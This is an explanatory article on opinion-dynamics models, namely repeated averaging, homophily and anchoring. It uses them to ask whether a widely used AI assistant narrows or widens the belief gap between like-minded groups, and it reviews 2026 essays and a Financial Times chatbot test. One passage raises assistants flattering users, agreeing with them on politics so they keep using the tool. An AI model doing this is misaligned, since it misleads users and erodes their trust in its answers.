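# Would a widely used AI assistant narrow or widen the gap between like-minded groups' beliefs?

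## How opinions spread in a network of like-minded groups

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's beliefs change as they hear the beliefs of others. Sociologists, economists, statisticians and engineers all work on it, mostly with simple mathematical models. In a typical model, each person's opinion is a number that they revise after hearing from friends, colleagues or the news. The social psychologist John French published one of the earliest such models in 1956. Later work has combined these models with people's long-observed tendency to talk mostly to others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily.

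Suppose two communities of equal size disagree about a factual matter, such as whether the local water supply is safe to drink. Members of each community talk mostly among themselves and only occasionally to people in the other. Then members of both start asking the same AI assistant about it. Their beliefs might move closer together because everyone now hears one source in common. They might move further apart if the assistant tells each side it is right, or if one side distrusts it. The two communities might also come to agree on a wrong answer. To judge the assistant's effect, we first need to know how the communities' beliefs would change without it.

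### Repeated averaging

The standard model carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. In the DeGroot model, each person's next opinion is a fixed weighted average of the opinions they hear now. Write xᵢ(t) for the opinion of person i in round t, and wᵢⱼ for the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1 and may include some weight on their own current opinion. The rule is then

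xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

With everyone's opinions in a column x and the weights in a matrix W, this shortens to x(t+1) = Wx(t). A round is one exchange of opinions and has no fixed duration.

DeGroot wanted a simple way for a panel of experts to merge their probability estimates (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017, *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*). In his method, each expert adjusts their estimate toward those of colleagues they trust, without needing to know what the whole panel thinks. French had used a special case of the same rule to measure how much power each member has over a group's collective opinion.

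A three-person network from the same tutorial is small enough to work out by hand. Ana talks to Ben, and Ben talks to Cleo, but Ana and Cleo never talk. Each person gives equal weight to every opinion they hear, including their own. So Ana and Cleo each move to the average of their own opinion and Ben's, while Ben moves to the average of all three. Suppose they are estimating the chance that a new bridge will open on time, and Ana starts at 80 percent, Ben at 10 percent and Cleo at 45 percent.

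| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 45 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| 3 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 37.7 |
| Limit | 40 | 40 | 40 |

They end up agreeing on 40 percent, lower than the 45 percent plain average of their starting estimates, because Ben started lowest and has the most listeners.

A person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influence, each multiplied by the weight that the listener gives them. Let a, b and c stand for the influence of Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ana gives her own opinion a weight of 1/2 and Ben gives it a weight of 1/3, so a = a/2 + b/3, which simplifies to a = 2b/3. The same reasoning gives c = 2b/3. Since the three numbers add up to 1, Ben's influence is 3/7 and the other two have 2/7 each. The final opinion is therefore (2 × 80 + 3 × 10 + 2 × 45)/7, or 40. This measure of influence is called eigenvector centrality in lecture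 notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

Proskurnikov and Tempo's conditions for this kind of agreement concern only who listens to whom, not the exact weights. Everyone reaches one opinion if the network is connected, meaning that a chain of listening leads from every person to every other, and aperiodic, which rules out endless cycling. For example, two people who each adopt the other's last opinion will swap views forever, but if either keeps even a little weight on their own current view, they will eventually agree.

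### Two like-minded groups

The next example replaces the three people with two large groups of equal size. Everyone in one group starts at +1 and everyone in the other at −1. Homophily is measured by h, the number of times more likely a link is between two people in the same group than between two people in different groups. With h = 1, people mix without regard to group. With h = 9, nine tenths of the opinions a person hears come from their own group.

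In general, a share h/(h+1) of what people hear comes from their own group and 1/(h+1) from the other. Write A and B for the two groups' average opinions. After one round of averaging they become

A′ = (hA + B)/(h+1) and B′ = (A + hB)/(h+1)

Subtracting one from the other gives

A′ − B′ = [(h−1)/(h+1)] × (A − B)

The belief gap, D = A − B, is the distance between the two groups' average opinions, and it starts here at D₀ = 2. The fraction in square brackets is the segregation index, λ, which is the share of the gap that remains after one round of averaging. At h = 9, λ is 8/10 = 0.8, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and so on, halving about every 3.1 rounds. The sum A + B never changes, so both averages move toward zero, halfway between their starting points.

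The calculation treats each group as a single person. Golub and Jackson (2012) justified that shortcut in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*. They studied large random networks in which the chance of a link between two people depends only on their groups. If people have enough links, the members of each group nearly agree within about one round, because they all hear a similar mix of people. After that, practically all the remaining disagreement is between the groups, and after t rounds the gap is λᵗ times its starting size. The same holds for two groups of unequal size, with an adjusted λ.

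Their main theorem is that a whole population of n people reaches close agreement in roughly log(n)/log(1/λ) rounds, an estimate correct to within a factor of two. For one million people, that is about 20 rounds at h = 3 and about 62 at h = 9.

In this model, the number of contacts each person has doesn't affect how quickly people reach agreement. If everyone doubles their contacts but keeps the same proportion inside their own group, each person still hears the same mix of opinions. A rumor, however, needs only one contact to pass it on, so extra links speed it up, while homophily makes hardly any difference. Golub and Jackson concluded that if technology makes communication easier and people use it to seek out more people like themselves, a society can become better connected but slower to agree.

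They also gave an example of how slowly real disagreements can fade. In October 2004, 47 percent of Republican poll respondents in the United States believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion, compared with 9 percent of Democrats. By March 2006, the figures were 41 and 7 percent. The gap had narrowed from 38 points to 34 in about sixteen months, and at that pace it would take around eight years to halve. The model would produce a slow, steady narrowing in a segregated population, but two polls are not enough to establish that averaging among friends caused this decline or that it would have continued.

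In this model, homophily does not create disagreement. Two groups that start with the same average opinion keep it, however little they mix, so there is a gap only where the traits that shape friendships are associated with different starting beliefs. As long as some links cross between the groups, homophily alone only delays agreement, because λ is below 1 and the gap shrinks toward zero. At h = 99, when only one contact in a hundred is with the other group, λ is 0.98 and the gap takes 34 rounds to halve.

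### Why some disagreement lasts

That result is hard to reconcile with ordinary experience, since many communities have been in contact for generations and still disagree. In the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Abelson found that a very wide class of models ended in universal agreement, and he wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a population that stays split.

People may never entirely let go of their first opinions. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, built a model in which the conditions that formed a person's first opinion, such as individual and group characteristics, keep affecting that person's opinion in every later round. A person can therefore keep being drawn toward their first opinion without being stubborn. For example, a farmer whose well once went bad still has that well, whatever the neighbors now think about the water.

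In the simplest version, which most later writers call the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each person keeps a weight γ on their own starting opinion and gives the remaining 1 − γ to the usual average:

x(t+1) = (1−γ)Wx(t) + γx(0)

The weight γ is the person's anchoring. When γ = 0, this is the DeGroot model again, which Friedkin and Johnsen treated as a limiting case of their own. When γ = 1, nobody changes their mind.

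For the two groups, averaging multiplies the gap by λ as before, but now only a share 1 − γ of each new opinion comes from averaging. The rest brings back the original gap. So

D(t+1) = (1−γ)λD(t) + γD₀

The gap stops changing when D(t+1) equals D(t). Solving for that value gives

D = γD₀ / (1 − (1−γ)λ)

With γ = 0.2, λ = 0.8 and a starting gap of 2, the top of the fraction is 0.4 and the bottom is 1 − 0.64, or 0.36. The gap therefore settles at 1.11, with one group near +0.56 and the other near −0.56. The gap shrinks quickly, to 1.68 after one round, 1.48 after two and 1.34 after three. After that, more conversation of the same kind changes it very little. These numbers are a convenient baseline for two segregated groups with no assistant.

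With anchoring, homophily affects how large a gap remains between the groups. If the two groups mixed freely, the same anchoring would leave a gap of only 0.4. Segregation at h = 9 makes the lasting gap nearly three times as large, because friends who started with similar views reinforce each person's own anchoring. The table compares several levels of homophily, first without anchoring and then with γ = 0.2.

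| Homophily (h) | Segregation index (λ) | Rounds for the gap to halve, no anchoring | Lasting gap from a start of 2, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | gap closes in one round | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 1.11 |
| 19 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 1.43 |
| 99 | 0.98 | 34 | 1.85 |

Golub and Jackson found the same pattern in networks with any number of groups. When people keep giving some weight to their starting opinions, the largest disagreement a network can sustain rises with homophily, and it rises faster the more segregated the network already is.

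The result is also sensitive to γ, which is hard to observe directly. At h = 9, the gap would be 0.42 with anchoring of 0.05 and 1.67 with anchoring of 0.5. The baseline of 1.11 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real pair of communities. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that the Friedkin–Johnsen model, unlike many competing models, has experimental support in small and medium-sized groups. Those findings may not hold for a society of millions.

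Friedkin and Johnsen also liked the model because, in their account, a single process of mutual influence produces both conformity and conflict. Sociologists who studied one or the other had long treated them as rival pictures of social life. In the model, a dissenter drifts toward the rest of the group when members' opinions start out close together, but the same process can leave opinions scattered when they start far apart.

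### Disagreement, extremity and inaccuracy

People often use "echo chamber" to mean that a group's members hear only each other, disagree with everyone else, hold extreme views and are wrong. The model is much easier to use if the phrase refers only to who hears whom. An echo chamber is then a group with high homophily, whose members hear mostly one another. Whether the group disagrees with outsiders, whether its views are extreme and whether they are false are separate questions.

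Disagreement is the gap between groups' beliefs, while extremity is how far opinions lie from the middle of the scale. More extreme groups can disagree less than moderate ones. Groups at +0.9 and +0.7 are both fairly extreme but nearly agree, while groups at +0.3 and −0.3 are moderate but three times as far apart. Researchers' use of "polarization" can hide this difference. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues, 2019) defines polarization as the existence of two distinct groups "not necessarily at opposite extremes", whereas in everyday speech the word usually suggests extremes.

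Averaging alone cannot make a population more extreme. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers in it, so the highest opinion in the population cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. Anchoring does not change this, because it only mixes in opinions that people held at the start. Two groups that begin at +1 and −1 may stay some way apart, but talk within them will not push either group past its starting point. For conversation or technology to make groups more extreme, the model needs something else, such as people who move away from views they dislike, or a source more extreme than its audience.

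Inaccuracy is distance from the truth, and a group can agree on an inaccurate belief. In the bridge example, suppose that the three starting estimates were independent and equally reliable. The best estimate would then be their plain average, 45 percent. The group settled on 40 percent because Ben's view counted for more than his evidence justified. This five-point difference is a learning gap, the distance between the belief a population settles on and the best estimate its pooled information would allow. More discussion will not close the gap because everyone already agrees.

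The error comes from double counting. Ben hears his own first opinion again in what Ana and Cleo report to him, and he treats it as new evidence. Fully rational people would correct for this, but the corrections become extremely complicated in a large network, and there is some experimental evidence that people simply average opinions instead. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) worked out when averaging still leads to the truth. If each person starts with an independent, imprecise signal of the true value, opinions converge to the truth as the society grows if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks toward zero. Many small errors cancel out in a large crowd, but one person's error persists if everybody keeps giving that person substantial weight. Golub and Jackson also found that whether a society reaches the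 truth is unrelated to how fast it approaches agreement.

Before a network reaches agreement, disagreement and inaccuracy can move in opposite directions. In their 2012 paper, Golub and Jackson analyzed a vote in which everyone wants the correct answer and starts with one piece of evidence for or against it. To illustrate their formulas, suppose the larger of two groups makes up 70 percent of the population, and 40 percent of its members have correct evidence, compared with 90 percent in the smaller group. Overall, 55 percent of people have correct evidence, so a vote before any discussion gives the correct answer.

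People then talk to each other, with λ at 0.8. After one round, average belief in the correct answer is 0.43 in the larger group and 0.83 in the smaller one, so the gap between the groups has narrowed from 0.5 to 0.4. But because the larger group has pooled its own misleading evidence, nearly all its members now lean toward the wrong answer, and a vote at this point would choose it. It takes five rounds for enough of the smaller group's evidence to reach the larger group and bring its average belief back above one half.

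## What one source heard by everyone does to the averaging

Suppose both groups now consult the same assistant, and it gives everyone the same answer. In the model, it is a broadcast source, which means everyone hears it but their opinions don't affect it. Its position, s, is a number on the same scale as people's opinions. In every round, each person gives it a weight β, their reliance on it, and divides the remaining 1 − β among the people they already listened to.

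Modelers studied such sources long before AI assistants existed. Noorazar and colleagues define "media" as an agent that never changes its opinion and has a direct link to everyone else. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe an older model by Taylor, in which sources such as the mass media hold fixed opinions and "persuasibility constants" set how strongly each source affects each person. This section assumes an assistant that neither tailors its answers to each user nor learns from what users tell it, though a real one may do either. The numerical examples are calculated here from the equations, with weights chosen for convenience, and the text names any published example they start from.

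### Without anchoring

In the DeGroot model, the two groups' averages after one round are now

A′ = (1−β)(hA + B)/(h+1) + βs and B′ = (1−β)(A + hB)/(h+1) + βs

The last term is the same in both, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

D(t+1) = (1−β)λD(t)

At h = 9 and β = 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of its size each round, compared with 0.8 without the assistant, so it halves in about 2.1 rounds instead of 3.1. The source's position doesn't affect this speed, because everyone replaces a tenth of what they hear with the same number, whether that number is 0 or +5.

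The position does determine where the groups end up. Write M for the midpoint between the two averages. Adding the two equations instead of subtracting them gives

M(t+1) − s = (1−β)(M(t) − s)

With β = 0.1, the midpoint's distance from the source shrinks by a tenth each round and halves about every 6.6 rounds. The table shows two groups that start at +1 and −1 and hear a source at +0.5.

| Round | First group | Second group | Gap | Midpoint |
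|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.77 | −0.67 | 1.44 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.61 | −0.42 | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The groups agree with each other long before they agree with the source. By round 10 the gap between them is almost gone, but their midpoint has moved only about two thirds of the way to the source's value of 0.5. The first group's average falls past 0.5 to 0.36 because the second group pulls it down, then climbs back as both groups approach the source.

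A smaller β delays this, but the end point is still exactly s. At β = 0.01, the gap between the groups halves every 3.0 rounds, hardly faster than with no assistant, and the distance to the source takes 69 rounds to halve. After t rounds, people's starting opinions account for a share (1−β)ᵗ of what anyone believes, and the source accounts for the rest. For any β above zero, the share from starting opinions approaches zero as the rounds continue.

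Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, proved a more general result about "stubborn" agents, who hold on to their starting opinions partly or completely. Their proof traces opinions back to their sources with a random walk. The walk starts at any person and moves repeatedly from a listener to one of the listener's contacts, chosen with probability equal to the weight the listener gives that contact. It stops when it reaches an agent who never changes. The chance of stopping at a particular agent equals the weight of that agent's opinion in the first person's final belief. If there is only one such agent, every walk stops there, so everyone ends up with that agent's opinion.

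Only one ordinary person needs to listen directly to the source, or "stubborn agent", as long as chains of listening connect all the ordinary people to each other. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019) proved this in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*. Earlier work had assumed that every ordinary person places some trust in the stubborn agent. They found the same outcome in a model where people see only each other's yes-or-no actions, such as whether a neighbor buys bottled water, and not the opinions behind them.

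Suppose only the first group uses the assistant, again with β = 0.1. The second group picks up the assistant's view only through its few contacts in the first, but both groups still end at s. In the long run, their distance from s shrinks by 4 percent a round instead of 10. One-sided use can also open a temporary gap between groups that agreed at first. If both start at 0 and the source is at +1, the users are 0.30 ahead after eight rounds, and the others catch up later.

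A broadcast source shifts opinion much faster than a stubborn individual. Ghaderi and Srikant bound the time one completely stubborn person takes to move a population of n people most of the way to that person's opinion. If everyone talks to everyone, it takes between roughly n and 2n rounds, since the stubborn person is one voice among many. If people stand in a ring and hear only their two neighbors, it can take up to about n²/4 rounds. For 1,001 people, that means 1,000 to 2,000 rounds when everyone talks to everyone and as many as 250,000 in the ring. A source that everyone hears directly with β = 0.1 needs about ten rounds, whatever the size or shape of the network.

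Everyone ends up with the source's opinion only because they keep consulting it and treat the same answer as new evidence each time, which is the double counting from the bridge example. If everyone asked the assistant once, with β = 0.1, and then went back to talking among themselves, it would have 10 percent of the influence on their final opinion. After seven consultations, it would have just over half.

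The result also requires a single source, or several that everyone weights alike. Two fixed sources act as one source at their weighted average if each source gets the same weight from everyone. Taylor found that outside sources typically leave a population divided, and this happens when the sources differ and people weight them differently.

### With anchoring

People who keep some weight on their own starting opinions now divide their attention three ways:

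x(t+1) = (1−β−γ)Wx(t) + γx(0) + βs

The source's position cancels from the gap as before, leaving

D(t+1) = (1−β−γ)λD(t) + γD₀

Solving for the lasting gap as before gives

D = γD₀ / (1 − (1−β−γ)λ)

The assistant narrows the gap but does not close it. With γ = 0.2, λ = 0.8 and a starting gap of 2, the gap falls from a baseline of 1.11 to 0.91 (0.4/0.44) at β = 0.1 and to 0.67 (0.4/0.60) at β = 0.3.

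*Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (Tian and Wang, 2016) shows that the Friedkin–Johnsen model is equivalent to a network in which each person's starting opinion is an extra leader that never changes. The assistant is then one of many fixed sources of opinion. A walk that traces an opinion back to its origin may stop at the assistant or at somebody's starting point, and the two groups have different starting points. Ghaderi and Srikant compare the system to an electrical circuit in which opinions are voltages. A single battery brings every point to the same voltage, but several batteries at different voltages keep the points apart.

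Proskurnikov and Tempo illustrate the contrast with four people who start at −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1, using influence weights from Friedkin and Johnsen's work. The third person never changes and all the others listen to that person, who is therefore "media" in Noorazar and colleagues' sense. Without anchoring, everyone ends at 0.6. When the other three are anchored, each by the weight they give themselves, they move toward 0.6 but stay apart. Solving the equations puts them at about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67.

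Reliance on the assistant can narrow the gap only so far. Suppose people stop listening to one another and give the assistant all the weight they don't put on their own starting opinions, so that β = 0.8. The gap is then 0.4, the same as if the two groups mixed freely and had no assistant. A common source can cancel the effect of segregation, but it can't remove the disagreement that comes from people's starting opinions unless they give those opinions less weight.

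The assistant therefore makes the most difference where groups are most segregated. The next table keeps γ at 0.2 and the starting gap at 2.

| Homophily (h) | Gap with no assistant | Gap at β = 0.1 | Gap at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 19 | 1.43 | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| 99 | 1.85 | 1.27 | 0.78 |

Grisold and Schneider (2026) found a similar pattern in a different way. In their simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, language models played people with assigned backgrounds and discussed 50 controversial statements over seven rounds, with or without an assistant. An assistant told to be neutral and given no information about the user shifted the final average rating by 0.123 points on a five-point scale in groups of similar people, and by 0.069 points in mixed groups.

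Grisold and Schneider's explanation is that like-minded groups drift toward extremes when left alone and a neutral assistant limits that drift. Plain averaging produces no such drift, so their simulation is stronger evidence for the pattern than for the averaging model. Their measure also captures the size of each shift but not its direction, and the simulated participants were language models.

Anchoring limits the assistant's influence over the midpoint too. If M₀ is the midpoint at the start, the groups settle around

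M = (γM₀ + βs)/(γ + β)

With γ = 0.2, the assistant has one third of the influence on the midpoint at β = 0.1 and 60 percent at β = 0.3. Homophily does not appear in this formula. If the assistant is at +0.5 and β = 0.1, the groups end near +0.62 and −0.29, with a midpoint of 0.17.

This protection lasts only while people's anchors stay fixed. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) includes a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model for a series of discussions, in which people's opinions at the end of one discussion become their anchors for the next. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, each full discussion then reduces the gap between the groups to 45 percent of its previous size, and the distance from their midpoint to the assistant's position to two thirds. After five discussions, the gap has fallen from 2 to 0.04, and the midpoint has moved 87 percent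 of the way to the assistant's position.

In a related result for groups without an assistant, Tian and Wang proved that people who would never fully agree on a single issue can reach agreement over a sequence of connected issues. Anchoring therefore resists a common source more strongly when the anchor is a lasting condition, such as a farmer's bad well, than when it is a first impression from a news story, which may be gone within a year.

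### What the assistant replaces

The averaging so far assumes that the assistant takes weight evenly from all of a person's conversations. In practice, it might replace some conversations more than others, which can reverse the result.

At h = 9 and γ = 0.2, each person gives a weight of 0.72 to their own group, 0.08 to the other group and 0.2 to their own starting opinion. Write p for the in-group weight and q for the cross-group weight. The lasting gap is then

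D = γD₀ / (1 − p + q)

Now give the assistant a weight of 0.08, and take all of it from one place at a time.

| What the assistant replaces | In-group weight | Cross-group weight | Anchoring | Lasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| In-group talk | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Cross-group talk | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| The person's own starting opinion | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.67 |

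An assistant that gives everyone the same answer narrows the gap to 0.91 if people consult it instead of their like-minded friends, but widens it to 1.43 if they consult it instead of the few people they know on the other side. The gap narrows most, to 0.67, if people give up some of their attachment to their own first opinions.

In the baseline case, the groups average +0.56 and −0.56. If the assistant is neutral, at 0, then replacing a view from someone's own group with the assistant's moves what a member of the first group hears down by 0.56, and replacing a view from the other group moves it up by the same amount. With anchoring unchanged, the gap therefore widens only if more than half of the conversation the assistant replaces was with the other group. This holds for a source at any position, because its position shifts both groups' averages equally.

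To widen the gap, the assistant would have to displace cross-group talk at more than h times the rate at which it displaces in-group talk. At h = 9, where only a tenth of conversation crosses between the groups, that means more than nine times the rate. This seems demanding, but it could happen if people asked an assistant the questions they would once have taken to an acquaintance with different experience, and kept talking to close friends as before. Whether it does happen can only be settled by evidence about which conversations assistants displace.

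Without anchoring, both groups end at s whichever kind of talk the assistant replaces, but the kind it replaces affects how fast the gap closes. Suppose the assistant's weight is 0.1. With no assistant, 80 percent of the gap remains after each round. If the assistant replaces in-group talk, 70 percent remains. If it replaces all cross-group talk, 90 percent remains, so the assistant prolongs the disagreement even though it eventually ends it.

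These calculations assume that hearing from the other group draws people toward it. In the main model of *Group Identity, Social Learning and Opinion Dynamics* (2021), the opinions of two opposed groups can settle on opposite sides of the truth even though everyone has access to an unbiased source of information. Where contact between opposed groups pushes them apart, replacing that contact with an assistant would narrow the gap instead of widening it.

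### Unbiased and accurate

A neutral source lies halfway between the two groups, but the truth may lie elsewhere. If the water is unsafe and one group has said so all along, a neutral assistant moves that group away from the truth while moving the other toward it. A source is unbiased if its errors average out to zero over many questions, so an unbiased source can still be wrong on a given question.

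Suppose 10,000 residents each estimate the percentage of local wells that are contaminated. Their errors are independent, as likely to be high as low, and typically 20 percentage points in size (the standard deviation). If they talk until they agree and all have equal influence, they settle on the average of their estimates. Most of the errors cancel, so the average is typically off by 20 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.2 points.

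Suppose the residents all repeatedly consult an assistant that is also unbiased, with a typical error of 5 points. The assistant is four times as accurate as any one resident. But in the DeGroot model everyone ends at its answer, so the whole population is typically off by 5 points, instead of 0.2 points for the residents' combined estimate. A statistician who pooled all the evidence would treat the assistant's answer as equal to the estimates of 16 residents and give it about 0.16 percent of the total weight, while repeated consultation gives it 100 percent.

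A crowd's errors cancel within each question, but a single source's errors can cancel only across questions. The assistant may estimate too high on wells and too low on bridges, and everyone shares its mistake on each subject. Once they agree, they no longer have disagreement as a sign that something is wrong.

Golub and Jackson, in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks*, give an example of how little attention one person needs to keep the lasting influence that stops a large population from reaching the truth. Everyone in the network listens to themselves and to one central person. If each follower gives the center a weight a, and the center gives all the followers together a weight δ, the center's influence is

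a / (a + δ)

The formula does not include the size of the population. With a = 0.1, the center has half of all influence when δ = 0.1 and 91 percent when δ = 0.01. A broadcast source has δ = 0, so it has all the influence. The center's errors dominate even when people give it little attention, as long as it gives them even less.

Several competing assistants would not necessarily solve the problem. Golub and Jackson proved that a population cannot reliably reach the truth if a small group, whose size stays fixed as the population grows, receives at least a minimum share of everyone's attention, directly or through others. A handful of assistants that everyone consults would be such a group. Many separate opinion leaders, each with a following in a different part of society, do much less harm as long as those parts have some contact with each other.

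Golub and Jackson also make an exception for opinion leaders whose information is better than everyone else's combined. That was nearly impossible in the well example, where residents' errors were assumed to be independent. Real neighbors read the same newspapers and repeat the same rumors, so their errors are likely to be correlated. If the correlation between any two residents' errors is 0.1, the typical error of the average is about 6.3 points, and adding more residents barely reduces it. With these numbers, the assistant's typical error of 5 points is smaller than the crowd's once the correlation exceeds about 0.06.

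A common source can therefore make a population more or less accurate, depending on how good the source is and how much independent information people already had. Homophily probably reduces that independence, because people who talk mostly to each other are also likely to have learned from the same places.

Anchoring reduces the effect of a shared error as well as limiting agreement. In the well example, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the assistant has a third of the influence on the population's average, which is then typically off by about 1.7 points instead of 5. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation in which language models passed their beliefs to each other in words. Each model distorted those beliefs in its own way, with one shifting everything downward. In groups that updated by the DeGroot rule, lopsided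 distortions accumulated until the agents confidently agreed on the wrong value. Groups built on the same models but anchored to their starting opinions moved only a little from where they should have been.

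## The case that a shared assistant brings beliefs closer

In the averaging model, an assistant that gives everyone the same answer usually narrows the gap between like-minded groups. In early 2026, several writers argued that real AI assistants were starting to have this effect, drawing on the history of media rather than network models. Most welcomed it, because they blame social media for splitting the public into groups that no longer share basic facts.

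### Converging and diverging media

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes technologies that push a population's beliefs apart from those that pull them together. A diverging medium gives people more varied accounts of the world. The printing press did this in sixteenth-century Europe by spreading Protestant ideas and letting scholars compare texts that contradicted each other. Social media does it by showing each user a different selection of posts. A converging medium makes the accounts people hear more alike, as American network television did from the 1950s to the 1990s. Matthews's provisional theory is that AI assistants are also a converging medium.

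The main example comes from an argument on X. In January 2026, an immigration officer, Jonathan Ross, shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. The investor Paul Graham posted about the killing, and people on the tech right attacked the post. Some users asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, to settle the argument using the video. Grok answered that Good had not been trying to run Ross over and that he was not justified in using lethal force. Many of the conservatives Musk had drawn to the thread disliked this answer. Matthews adds that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers, perhaps with a few more caveats.

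The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts and editors to the general public, and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, published that March. An assistant can answer a person's particular doubts at any length, and it is polite, so accepting its correction doesn't feel like giving in to a condescending expert. Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus* reports that Williams connects this to an old proposal by the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wanted expert bureaus to assemble the facts and explain them to the public.

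The economist Noah Smith gives the version closest to the averaging model, in an essay that Asia Times republished. A Democrat who talks about politics mostly hears other Democrats, who also mostly hear Democrats. An assistant's training data comes from both parties, so a Democrat who uses one hears something nearer to the national average. If the two groups are at +1 and −1 and h = 9, the friends of someone in the first group average +0.8, while the national average is 0. Any weight that person moves from friends to the assistant pulls them toward the middle.

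### The premises

Put together, these essays rest on three premises:

- The leading assistants give nearly the same answers, whichever company makes them and whoever is asking.
- People consult them on questions of fact and give the answers some weight.
- The customers who pay most need accurate answers, so companies have a reason not to tell each user what that user wants to hear.

The demand for accuracy is there to explain why the answers should stay common, and why the groups should meet somewhere near the truth.

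*Are you there Grok?*, an essay in The Argument, makes the fullest case that different AI models give similar answers. Few organizations can afford to train a leading model. The models' training data overlaps heavily and gives newspapers, Wikipedia and academic publishers far more weight than their share of the internet. The researchers come from a pool of a few thousand people who move between the same companies. In later stages, the companies train their models to follow mainstream expert opinion and avoid fringe positions. In a test the essay describes, the journalist Kelsey Piper put the same 15 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek in several languages. All three tended to express liberal, secular values, even in languages whose typical speakers don't share them. According to the essay, xAI has had limited success in moving Grok to the right.

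AI assistants with similar values can still disagree about a particular claim. Smith cites a study by Renault and colleagues of about 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI service, to check posts on X between February and September 2025. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time, and 13.6 percent of the time one rated the claim true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok matched human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0 percent of the time. People presumably ask about posts that are harder to judge than most, and the versions of Grok that developers use did better. Still, the two assistants disagreed too often to be quite a single source.

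The evidence that people ask assistants about facts is stronger. Matthews cites an internal OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use was asking for information or advice. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, reports a Pew survey in which 42 percent of American adults used chatbots to search for information, more than for any other purpose. People in both parties do this. In the Renault study, Republican-leaning accounts were more likely than Democratic ones to ask for a fact-check, even though the two services rated Republican posts false more often, as Hanania (2026) points out.

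Kotran and Hanania both make the commercial argument. Kotran argues that AI companies build for lawyers, bankers and consultants, who can't use a model that gets facts wrong, and that everyone else gets much the same product. Hanania argues that there is little demand for a partisan assistant, because people choose products that work. In 2021, conservative influencers promoted a $500 "Freedom Phone" that was a rebranded Android phone normally sold for $119. Hanania also expects trust to carry over from everyday uses, so that someone whose assistant has correctly explained why their car is dripping will be more willing to believe it about an election.

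However, businesses' demand for accuracy may not determine how an assistant handles politics. A company can supply an assistant that gives lawyers correct citations and still agrees with users about immigration. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), an essay on the blog From Arse to Elbow, points to a commercial motive for such agreement, since people stop using a tool that keeps telling them they are wrong. Williams accepts that flattery and personalization introduce real biases, but expects assistants to remain more reliable than most of the sources people would otherwise use. The UK's AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with chatbots became better informed, but only about as much as people who used ordinary search engines.

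### The Financial Times test

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the *Financial Times* on March 28, 2026, John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure which way conversations with chatbots would move people. He used tens of thousands of answers about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. An earlier article had used the same data to show that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media.

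Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* describes the design. Each chatbot discussed 61 topics, each several times, with users simulated by language models. Half came with no information about their politics, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch assigned simulated users to chatbots using YouGov data on which AI products each party's supporters prefer. According to a critical reply by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), the test calculated a user's opinion after the conversation by averaging the user's first position, weighted at 80 percent, with the chatbot's response, weighted at 20 percent.

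| Chatbot | Average direction | Effect on most users | Effect on hardliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Toward the center-right | A push to the right | Moves hardline conservatives toward the center |
| GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek | Toward the center-left, by similar amounts | A slight push to the left | Moves people on the far left toward the center |

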